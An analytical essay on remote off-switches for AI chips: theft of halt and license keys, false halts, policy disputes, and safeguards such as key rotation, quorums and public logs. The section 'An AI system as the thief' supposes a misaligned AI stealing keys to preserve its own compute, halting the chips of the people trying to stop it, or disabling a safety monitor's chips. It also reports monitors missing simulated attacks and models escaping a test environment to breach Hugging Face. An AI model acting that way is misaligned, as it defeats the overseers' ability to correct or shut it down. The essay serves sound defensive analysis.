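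A rival would also have to consider retaliation. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff based on threats of sabotage requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the more basic objection that MAIM works only on governments that already believe in it, and that, as with nuclear weapons, there may always be someone who doesn't. A government that had never accepted MAIM's rules could mistake a halt for the start of a war, especially if the thief had waited for a crisis, when a halt would be most useful. *Against racing to AGI* also acknowledges that an unrestrained race to build advanced AI would raise the risk of escalation.

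China would have less to fear than the United States from having its chips halted in retaliation. An American halt system would mostly cover American-designed chips, and China has limited access to the best of them. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-center chips to China in its third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them. But the United States could retaliate in other ways.

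Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries, so a broad halt order could stop their work along with the rival's. Since November 19, Washington has required a license to ship advanced chips to any data center that supplies a lot of computing power to companies in countries barred from buying them, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports. The company renting out the chips can also cut off a customer without a halt key. Schneider, Patel and Nanos's *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?* discusses rented computing power as a "kill switch" over Chinese firms.

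A thief might gain more from spying than from halting chips. An intruder inside a halt authority could learn who owns which chips, where the chips are and how heavily the owners use them. With a firmware key, a thief might be able to plant firmware that copies AI models from the chips' memory. A mass shutdown would alert the victim and end the spying. Storm-0558 kept its attack on Microsoft's customers small, apparently to avoid detection.

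The nuclear history that Hendrycks and colleagues draw on has evidence both for and against a rival using a stolen key. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not do it. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges, but its makers designed it so that the damage would look like mechanical trouble, and it stayed hidden for a long time.

A private company would have even less reason to cause a false halt. It would risk prosecution for a lead of a few weeks, and it would probably use the same type of chip as its competitor.

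A state probably would not use a stolen stop key in peacetime. It would be more likely to do so at the start of a war, when it already expects retaliation and a few weeks of disruption could be decisive. The Viasat attack fits that pattern. A government might also use the key if it believed a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage, which is the situation MAIM addresses, though there is no comparable case to learn from. Forged licenses, by contrast, reveal little, can be issued repeatedly, and give nobody an immediate reason to retaliate, so anyone who stole a license key and had chips to run would probably start using it at once.

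### An AI system as the thief

A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might want a halt key because it needs computing power to keep running. With a license key, it could keep rented or hijacked chips working after the authority stopped issuing licenses. With a stop key, it could shut down the chips of people trying to stop it.

AI companies already rely partly on AI to defend themselves, so a rival could benefit from shutting down their chips. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a system at OpenAI in which an AI monitor reads other models' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitor presumably needs the same kind of chips as the models it watches. If a forged order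 stopped the monitor's chips, the agents would run unwatched unless OpenAI had arranged for them to stop whenever the monitor did.

The AI system would have to choose its targets carefully, because a halt order to every chip of a popular type would probably stop its own chips too.

Getting the key might not require a break-in. A chip maker that let AI agents write, test and release firmware would give them much the same access as a trusted employee. Other AI systems would monitor the agents, but imperfectly. In a test that Axios describes, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run. The research organization METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

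In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left their test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. Neither Reason nor Axios reports that the models stole a vendor's signing key. OpenAI has since overhauled its monitoring and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that is the company's own assessment.

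The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence that AI agents can break into a well-known technology company, but much weaker evidence that they would go after a halt key. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, told Reason that by most accounts the models were directed to do something, did it, and found security flaws along the way. To steal a halt key for its own protection, a system would need to care about staying switched on and plan well ahead.

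If such a system did exist, most of a state's reasons to hold back would not apply to it, because it would have no cities or trade to threaten. It would still have a reason to avoid attention, because people could cut the power to any building they knew it was using.

### What a false halt would do to the next real one

Even if the authority recovered quickly from a false halt, owners would remember it, and under a stop-command design they can protect themselves by blocking the channel that carries the orders. Suppose the authority can reach 90,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000. If the owners of 40 percent of the reachable chips disconnect them after a false halt, the next genuine order reaches 54,000 chips, and the other 46,000 keep running. Even owners with nothing to hide may disconnect because the false halt lost them three weeks of business.

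Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys after an outage, and that decision later helped a thief. This is the closest precedent for dropping a security measure because it caused disruption. Poland's railways put up with false alarms from their radio-stop signal, but it protects their own drivers and passengers. An off-switch for AI chips would mostly protect people other than its owner, who would be less willing to tolerate false alarms.

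Under a license design, owners would ask for longer licenses instead. If an interruption persuaded the authority to extend licenses from 7 days to 90, and renewal dates were spread evenly, a later genuine halt would leave half the chips running after 45 days. Owners could also buy chips that need no license. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed license-controlled chips in 2024, said countries with access to advanced chips would need to coordinate so that all of them had the mechanism, according to Axios. Coordination would be harder after a false halt, since every government would have heard its own companies complain.

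A rival might use a stolen key to cause a false halt and discredit the system. A state that expected the authority to halt its chips one day could halt a few thousand chips belonging to honest owners at a quiet moment, let the press find out that the key had leaked, and wait for other owners to disconnect their chips from the system. No published proposal appears to have been tested against this tactic, and nobody knows how owners would react.

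### The dispute over building an off-switch at all

Nvidia argues that a kill switch is a vulnerability no matter who holds it. The main precedent it cites is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. The government would have kept copies of the keys to listen in. Nvidia says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, that its design created central weaknesses adversaries could exploit, and that the mere existence of a government backdoor undermined users' confidence.

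The Clipper Chip is a fair precedent, but it supports a slightly different worry. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published its best-known flaw, which let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access to it. The equivalent for an AI chip would be a user blocking the halt command. The Clipper Chip failed mainly because hardly anyone wanted to buy it, not because someone stole the government's keys.

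Nvidia's phrase "single points of failure" can refer to the chip or to the key. Designers can avoid a single point of failure within a chip. Ansari contrasts designs that put the whole check in one protected processor with Petrie's, which spreads it over thousands of small blocks. But if all those blocks trust the same halt key, the key is still a single point of failure for the entire fleet. Nvidia is right about that, though its firmware key already has some of the same weakness, and Nvidia does not propose to give up that key.

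Nvidia also rejects the comparison with phones that owners can wipe remotely, because the phone's user chooses to have that feature. Hendrycks and colleagues make this comparison when they liken licensed chips to iPhones that can be deactivated after a theft. Nvidia's argument is stronger, because a phone's owner uses the feature against a thief, while an export authority would use a halt key against whoever is operating the chip. Nvidia's own analogy is a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, which is close to what the Texas dealer did in 2010.

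Nvidia has since become less insistent on letting customers choose, at least for tracking. TechPowerUp notes that Fleet Intelligence was largely optional until Nvidia imposed it on foreign neoclouds. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. These measures don't disable chips, but they show that Nvidia will impose a control on buyers when the political pressure is strong enough.

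China raised its objection before Nvidia published that statement. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, reducing its performance to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor. The suspicion also suited China's aim of getting its companies to buy Chinese chips. But it had some basis, because Reuters had reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips as a physicist, planned a bill that would have regulators stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

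The US government would be the legitimate holder of the halt key, so it hardly matters to Beijing whether a thief could steal it.

Other importing countries, even those friendly to Washington, have a similar worry. In *'Kill switch'*, an Indian newspaper column, Sharma (2026) imagines the United States requiring a manufacturer to switch off the chips in another country's active defense system. He also notes no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting that it remotely disabled chips over an export violation. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls remote disablement "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". He compares it to the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. The F-35 has no kill switch, but it needs maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that the United States can withhold.

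European governments could not easily switch to chips of their own. Kellerman cites the EU's goal of raising its share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 percent by 2030, and an estimate that it will reach 11.7 percent. So for some years they might have to accept American off-switches or go without the best chips. Their distrust of the American authority that holds the key also makes a theft more damaging, because they may not believe the authority when it says that a thief sent the order.

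Supporters reply that having no off-switch also carries risks. The Commerce Department office that enforces export controls has so few resources that catching smugglers is almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Kellerman, who is not a supporter, cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Axios describes kill switches as a possible last line of defense against dangerous AI systems, but notes that nobody yet knows whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

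Supporters also say they don't need perfect security. Hendrycks and colleagues want firmware controls to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and Ansari thinks the right standard is the one nuclear inspectors use, where tampering may be possible but leaves evidence. These standards are sensible when the risk is that some chips might escape control. They are less reassuring about false halts, because a single stolen stop key could halt a whole fleet, and evidence of tampering would come too late to help its owners.

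The license system in *Superintelligence Strategy* is also in some tension with MAIM. If rivals are as ready to sabotage AI projects as MAIM assumes, the system gives them one more thing to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that data centers are already easy to sabotage, so a halt key adds little. They also list "joint off-switches", which several states would control together, among the ways to make MAIM more stable. A state that shared control of the switch would have less need to steal a key.

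Some of the supporters' replies apply to tracking but not to halting. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that location checks would not be a backdoor because the software would be transparent and the chip's owner would control it. An off-switch can be transparent, but it is useless against smugglers if the owner controls it. The distinction may soon matter in Congress, because Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a license, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). He also says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him it could meet the tracking requirements in the present bill, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

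An off-switch could be worth building even if a thief might one day abuse it, but that depends on quantities nobody knows. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a false halt that costs $10 billion, an average loss of $100 million a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 0.1 percent chance of an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and that the switch would prevent it half the time. The switch would then save an average of $500 million a year, far more than false halts cost. But if so many owners had disconnected their chips that it would work only 5 percent of the time, it would save $50 million a year and do more harm than good.

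## Which safeguards would limit the damage, and what do they cost?

Whether an off-switch does more good than harm depends partly on how likely someone is to steal the halt key and how much damage they could do with it. Engineers who build software update systems face the same two questions, because whoever can sign an update can take over the computers that install it. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) define a key's risk as the probability that someone steals it multiplied by the damage that would follow. They acknowledge that neither can be measured exactly, but a safeguard can lower one without changing the other. They designed their system on the assumption that some keys would leak.

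The table applies eight safeguards to the three main cases. The entries are judgments about what would probably have happened if the company had been using the safeguard before the theft.

| Safeguard | Nvidia, 2022 | Microsoft, 2023 | MSI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | Prevented the theft | Unknown, because the route is unknown | Prevented the theft |
| Scheduled rotation | No help, since both certificates had expired | Limited the reach to about a month | No help for computers already sold |
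| Short validity, enforced by the verifier | Stopped new forgeries | Same as rotation | Stopped forgeries, but also old computers |
| Separate keys per batch | Little help | Limited the reach to a few customers | Limited the reach only if MSI stored the keys apart |
| Separate keys for separate powers | Already limited the reach | Failed, because a check was missing | Failed, because MSI stored the keys together |
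| Quorum | Prevented forgery, if Windows had required it | Impractical for login tokens | Prevented forgery, if Boot Guard had required it |
| Independent revocation path | Existed, but was costly to use | Existed and worked | Limited the reach |
| Public log of signatures | Little help | Sped up discovery | Little help |

### Keeping the key in hardware

Hardware security modules would have kept Nvidia's and MSI's signing keys out of the files that the intruders copied. Unless Nvidia still needed its two old keys, it could have destroyed them when their certificates expired, which would have been even cheaper.

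At Microsoft, a hardware security module would have prevented a leak through a crash dump, but it would not have stopped an insider who copied the key before it was put in the module. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended isolated storage for keys but accepted that traditional modules may not handle the volume of signatures some services need.

An intruder may not need to steal a signing key to misuse it. In August 2008, attackers got into the signing systems of Fedora and Red Hat, two popular versions of the Linux operating system. Fedora kept its key on a server, protected by a passphrase that staff typed on the same machine, so an attacker could have recorded their keystrokes. Red Hat used custom hardware that gave up the key only to someone with physical access, and it believed the key was safe. But the attacker still got the system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a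 program for logging in to other computers.

Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key. With a halt key, signing access is less dangerous than the key itself if orders expire, as licenses do in Petrie's 2025 design. If orders don't expire, an intruder who spent an hour in the authority's signing system could sign a stop order for every chip and use it in a war two years later.

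The cost of modules depends on how often the key has to sign. A stop key might sign a few orders a year, plus some for drills, so the authority could keep it in a safe, though fetching it would take hours. The license key in Petrie's 2025 design would have to sign about 23,000 times a second, so it would need many modules always connected to the systems requesting signatures.

### Rotation and expiry

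Rotation shortens the time a thief can use a stolen key, though it doesn't prevent the theft. The Board suggested automatic rotation, for example every month. On that schedule, the 2016 Microsoft key would have been useless long before 2023. If Storm-0558 had stolen a current key, it would have had at most a month to use it, less than the at least six weeks it spent in some mailboxes.

An expiry date on a signing certificate helps only if the verifier enforces it, and Windows did not enforce the dates on Nvidia's leaked certificates. Enforcing them would have blocked new forgeries, but also genuine old drivers that lacked a trusted timestamp.

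An expiry date on MSI's Boot Guard keys would have stopped the thieves eventually. It would also have stopped every affected computer from starting unless the owner installed new firmware in time. A chip that trusts a halt key with an expiry date has the same problem, so the authority would have to replace the key before it expires. *The Update Framework*, a software distribution system created by Samuel and colleagues, puts an expiry date on every list it signs. In a Thomson Reuters (2026) repository that uses the framework, the most frequently signed list expires after about a week. The top-level list lasts about a year, and the company starts signing its replacement 60 days before it expires.

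Rotating keys is awkward if the chip has no room for new ones. If the authority wanted a new license key every month for five years, the chip would need 60 public keys of about 256 bits each. That is about 15,000 bits, far more than the tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits that Petrie guesses an H100 might have. A factory could hardwire all 60, but the authority would have to create the matching signing keys before making the chip, so a thief who broke in during the first month could steal the keys for all five years.

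It would be better for the chip to store one long-lived public key. The authority would keep the matching private key offline and use it once a month to approve a new license key. The chip must then be able to tell when a month has passed. Samuel and colleagues warn that someone who can change a computer's clock may be able to defeat expiry dates, and a smuggler has complete control over the chip's surroundings.

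They also mention a kind of expiry that needs no clock, in which the verifier stops trusting a key after it has signed a set number of times. An AI chip could accept 30 daily licenses under one license key and then require a newly approved key. The chip would have to keep the count when it lost power, or its owner could reset the count by switching the chip off and on. Petrie's main 2025 design has no memory that survives a loss of power, although he describes a variant that records each license permanently.

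Changing keys can also lock out outdated verifiers. When Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software, replaced the top of its chain of trust, people using the first version of its main tool had to update, and its Rust software could not yet read the new format. Sigstore could post a notice and promise a fix, but under a license design, chips that could not read the new format would stop when their last licenses ran out.

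### Separate keys for separate powers

Approving a license key once a month and signing licenses all day are different jobs, and giving them different keys is the central idea of The Update Framework. Its original design had four signing roles:

- The root role lists which keys may sign for each role, including its own.
- The targets role lists the genuine updates and their hashes.
- The release role lists the current version of every other list, so that an attacker cannot mix old lists with new ones.
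- The timestamp role frequently signs a short statement of which release list is the latest.

An automated server can hold the timestamp key, since signing that statement is a routine task. A thief who steals only this key can hide new updates from users until one of the other lists expires, but cannot make them install anything. To install malware, the thief needs the timestamp, release and targets keys together, and the root keyholders can then replace all three. Someone with enough root keys can do all of this, so the keyholders keep the root keys offline and rarely use them.

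The Update Framework's documentation gives a general rule that keys kept online should pose no immediate risk to users if stolen. Mathewson (2009) made a similar claim about Thandy, the framework's predecessor, which he helped build for the anonymity network Tor. At worst, he wrote, an attacker who controlled the main server could block updates, and users would be able to detect this. Uptane, a standard for updating car software, also divides signing duties among roles so that one stolen key need not compromise the whole system.

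Keeping signing keys separate protected Nvidia's processors in 2022, because the leaked driver keys could not sign firmware. Microsoft and MSI also had separate keys, but Microsoft's mail service did not check which kind of key was used, and MSI lost its manifest and policy keys in a single theft.

For AI chips, the authority could use one key to stop chips, another to restart them and a third to issue licenses. The maker would keep the firmware key, and the offline root key would only be able to approve or cancel the others. Dividing the keys this way would make theft less damaging, but an organization has to recruit and train separate people to look after them. Thomson Reuters' repository assigns its nominally separate root and targets roles to the same person, whose single signature is enough for each, so a thief would need to rob or deceive only one person to get both. It is unclear whether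 any product depends on that repository.

### Separate keys for each batch

Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys. In a fleet of 100,000 chips divided into 20 equal batches, each key would cover 5,000 chips, so a thief who stole one key could affect 5 percent of the fleet.

Dividing 100,000 chips among 20 batch keys doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose each key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year. With a single key, the average exposure is 1 percent of 100,000 chips, or 1,000 chips a year. With 20 keys the average is the same, 20 times 1 percent of 5,000, but the chance that a thief gets at least one key rises from 1 percent to about 18 percent, if the thefts are independent. Exchanging a rare disaster for more frequent, smaller incidents is probably still worthwhile, because a thief who could halt only 5,000 chips would have much less reason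 to try, and the authority could recover from a small incident more easily.

The advantage disappears if the authority stores all 20 keys in one place, as MSI did with its four Boot Guard keys. Samuel and colleagues point out that keys stored together are only as secure as a single key, and recommend storing keys on separate systems and encrypting them with different passwords.

Batches also need to follow some sensible boundary, such as the data center. If every data center had chips from all 20 batches, a thief with one key could halt 5 percent of the chips in each. That could interrupt any large training run that needed all its chips working together, at least until the operator reorganized the work. If each batch went to a single data center instead, the thief could shut down that data center completely but would not affect the others.

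Cloud companies already limit keys in this way. According to the Board, Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair, and Amazon derives signing keys that can authorize only one specific action.

Managing many keys need not require much computing power. When Samuel and colleagues tested their framework with Python's public software library, they gave each of more than 8,000 packages its own signing role. The resulting list took up 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes when compressed, about as much data as the existing tool downloaded on each run. An AI chip would need to store only the public key for its own batch, but the vendor would have the added work of guarding each signing key separately.

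### Requiring several signatures

A quorum rule requires a set number of separate keyholders to sign before an order counts. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that two-thirds of the approved regulators might have to sign each license. Sigstore already uses a quorum to protect its root of trust. Five people each hold one hardware key, and by default three must sign.

The benefit is easy to calculate if the thefts are independent. If each of n keys has probability p of being stolen, the chance that a thief holds at least k of them is the sum of C(n,i) × p^i × (1−p)^(n−i) for i from k to n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i keys out of n.

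Suppose any three of five keys together can sign an order, and each key independently has a 5 percent chance of being stolen. The chance that a thief gets exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.00113, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys from five. Adding the much smaller chances of getting four or five brings the total to about 0.0012, or 1 in 860. With a single key, the chance would be 1 in 20.

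A genuine order can fail too, because keyholders fall ill, travel or lose their tokens. The authority cannot collect three signatures if three or more of the five keyholders are unreachable. If each has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable, the same formula puts the probability of this at about 0.0086, compared with 0.1 for a single keyholder. A three-of-five rule therefore makes both kinds of failure less likely than a single key does.

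The table shows what happens as the authority changes the number of signatures it requires.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief has enough keys | Chance that a genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

For a stop key, the middle column gives the risk of a false halt and the last column gives the risk of a blocked halt. Requiring more signatures makes a false halt less likely but a blocked halt more likely. The authority can reduce both risks only by adding keyholders, guarding the keys better or making the holders easier to reach.

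With a license key, the risks are reversed. A thief with enough keys can block a halt, and honest owners' chips stop if too few keyholders turn up. Suppose the five holders had to meet once a week to sign licenses. If each meeting had a 0.86 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 36 percent. Spare licenses would cover a missed week, but they would also delay a genuine halt.

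A quorum of people also cannot sign two billion licenses a day. It could approve each month's license key and let machines do the signing, but an intruder who took over those machines could issue licenses until the approval ran out. Microsoft's login tokens have the same problem because they are issued too often for people to approve each one. Nvidia and MSI signed software far less often, so a quorum would have been practical for them. It would have protected them only if Windows and Boot Guard had required more than one signature and the companies had stored the keys separately.

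### When the keyholders have something in common

The quorum calculation assumes that stealing one key doesn't make it easier to steal another. If all five keyholders used the same type of device, a flaw in it could expose all five keys. If there is a 1 percent chance that someone finds and uses such a flaw, the chance that a thief can sign orders rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent, nearly ten times higher. Adding more keyholders with the same device would hardly lower that chance, because almost all of it comes from the shared flaw.

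Keys generated by the same software can share its flaws. Flaws in key-generation software have repeatedly produced weak keys that an attacker could quickly work out, and thousands of keys in active use were affected. Samuel and colleagues therefore recommend using different types of key and different software to generate them, although their own software supported only one type at the time.

Sigstore chose its first five keyholders from a range of industries, companies and regions, according to *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) from CNCF, a foundation that hosts many open-source projects. This makes it harder for one employer or government to pressure all five. The announcement also describes a plan for them to create their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream. But Sigstore's instructions specify the same brand of token, the YubiKey, for all of them.

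Keyholders can also rely on the same source of information. If all five approve whatever appears on a screen run by the same authority, an intruder who controls the screen can get five genuine signatures for a false order. Each holder would need a separate way to confirm the order, such as a phone call to someone they know. An AI system that could imitate a colleague's voice would weaken that check, so holders might have to meet in person. Each check makes it less likely that enough holders will sign in time.

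An international quorum, in which governments hold the keys, could prevent any single country from halting another's chips, but a group of allies could refuse to sign a halt that the treaty required. Under a license design, they could refuse to renew a rival's licenses. Petrie notes that the choice of signers is not only technical, because it depends on which organizations are responsible for regulating the chips.

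### Canceling a key without using it

After the 2008 break-in, Fedora sent its users a new key in a package signed with the old one, which the attacker might have had. Anyone with the old key could have sent users a different replacement in the same way.

The Update Framework avoids this by letting the root keyholders cancel any of the other keys. Samuel and colleagues distinguish explicit revocation, in which a message to the verifier cancels a key, from implicit revocation, in which trust in the key expires automatically. Explicit revocation is faster, but an attacker who controls the verifier's connection can block the message. Implicit revocation doesn't depend on a message getting through, so it is the only kind likely to work on a smuggled chip.

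Microsoft could cancel its login key, and could have blocked Nvidia's certificates in Windows, without using the stolen keys, but MSI had no higher key to fall back on. A second public key in the fuses, with its private key stored elsewhere, would have let MSI move honest owners to a clean key and then reject the old one.

The key that cancels other keys is also dangerous. Someone who stole it could cancel the genuine license key and replace it with their own, or cancel it without a replacement and let every chip run out of licenses. Using it should therefore require the largest quorum in the system. If thieves got enough root keys anyway, the authority would need some other trusted route to the chips, such as technicians visiting each site. The Bristol Cryptography Blog's *Notes from CCS'10* (2010) praised the framework because careful engineering can "ease (if not solve)" this worst case,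 which seems true for chips too.

### Recording every order in public

The authority could publish each stop order or license in a log that anyone can read. The log's operator would return a signed receipt, and chips would reject any order that came without one. A thief with only the halt key would have to publish any forged order in the log to get a receipt. The authority could compare the log with its own records and find any order it had not issued.

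Logging would help most against forged licenses, which otherwise leave few traces. Chips would require a log receipt even when offline, so a smuggler could not avoid the log by disconnecting. Operators would notice a forged stop order when their chips stopped, so logging stop orders would add little unless they took effect only after a delay.

A log would have made little difference in the Nvidia and MSI cases, because the thieves announced what they had taken. At Microsoft, even a private record of issued tokens could have exposed the first forgery in mid-May 2023, a month before the State Department noticed anything. The Board noted that this check does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login system. It would not work for offline chips either, so they would need the receipt.

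The Board also wanted cloud companies to record all access to their signing keys and keep the records for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. It thought ten years might be appropriate for some records. Microsoft might have been able to use such records to find out when and how its key was stolen, though they would not have stopped the theft. Some cloud companies also hide a secret pattern in the tokens they issue, so that they can spot a forgery made by someone who has only the key. A halt authority could cheaply do the same with its orders, though a thief who studied enough genuine orders might learn the pattern.

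A public license log could reveal how many chips each company runs and when it adds more. The authority could publish only hashes of the licenses, which would hide the details but still let it spot a forgery. At two billion licenses a day, the log would also be enormous, so a practical version would probably record one entry per chip or per data center. If the log's operator went offline, chips would reject genuine orders, even in an emergency.

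### Delays, rate limits and cancellation

All these safeguards make it harder to issue a halt order, and some make it harder even for authorized people. The published chip designs give little detail on how to slow down or reverse a halt, so the options here are untested.

The simplest safeguard is a delay. If chips waited 24 hours before obeying a stop order, and the order appeared in a public log at once, the authority would have a day to disown a forgery. But in a real emergency, the dangerous system could keep running for that day, and whoever ran it would know that a halt was coming.

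A rate limit would spread the halt out. Each chip could wait a random time of up to 20 hours before stopping, so the chips wouldn't need to coordinate. If a forged order reached 90,000 chips, about 4,500 would stop in the first hour. If owners disconnected the rest after six hours, 27,000 would have stopped. A genuine halt would also take 20 hours to finish. Large training runs would get the least protection, because they could be interrupted as soon as the first few chips stopped. For the same reason, a genuine halt would affect such a run almost immediately.

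Another possibility is to let a single key order a short pause and require a quorum for anything longer. The pause could end automatically after 24 hours, which a chip could measure by counting its own clock cycles. A thief who stole that key could stop 90,000 chips for a day, a loss of 90,000 chip-days, compared with 1.9 million if the chips were down for three weeks. Chips would have to refuse a second pause within, say, a month, or the thief could keep repeating it. In an emergency, the authority could stop the chips immediately and use the day to gather three signatures. This option seems the most promising, though the authority could use the quick key only once before it needed the quorum.

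If any one of five keyholders could cancel a halt, a thief would have a 23 percent chance of holding a key that could undo a genuine one. If cancellation took three signatures, it would be as slow to organize as the halt itself. Two signatures might be a reasonable compromise, since a thief would have only a 2.3 percent chance of holding two keys, and the authority could almost always find two keyholders. Letting the chip's owner cancel would protect honest companies best, but it would also let the operator of a dangerous system ignore the halt.

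The right safeguards depend on the purpose of the off-switch. An authority trying to make smuggled chips worthless can wait a month, so it could delay shutdown orders, require many keyholders to approve them, and give honest owners long licenses. An authority trying to stop an AI system from copying itself to other computers might have only minutes. It could limit the key for immediate shutdowns to a short list of the largest data centers, where staff could also cut the power if the order failed.
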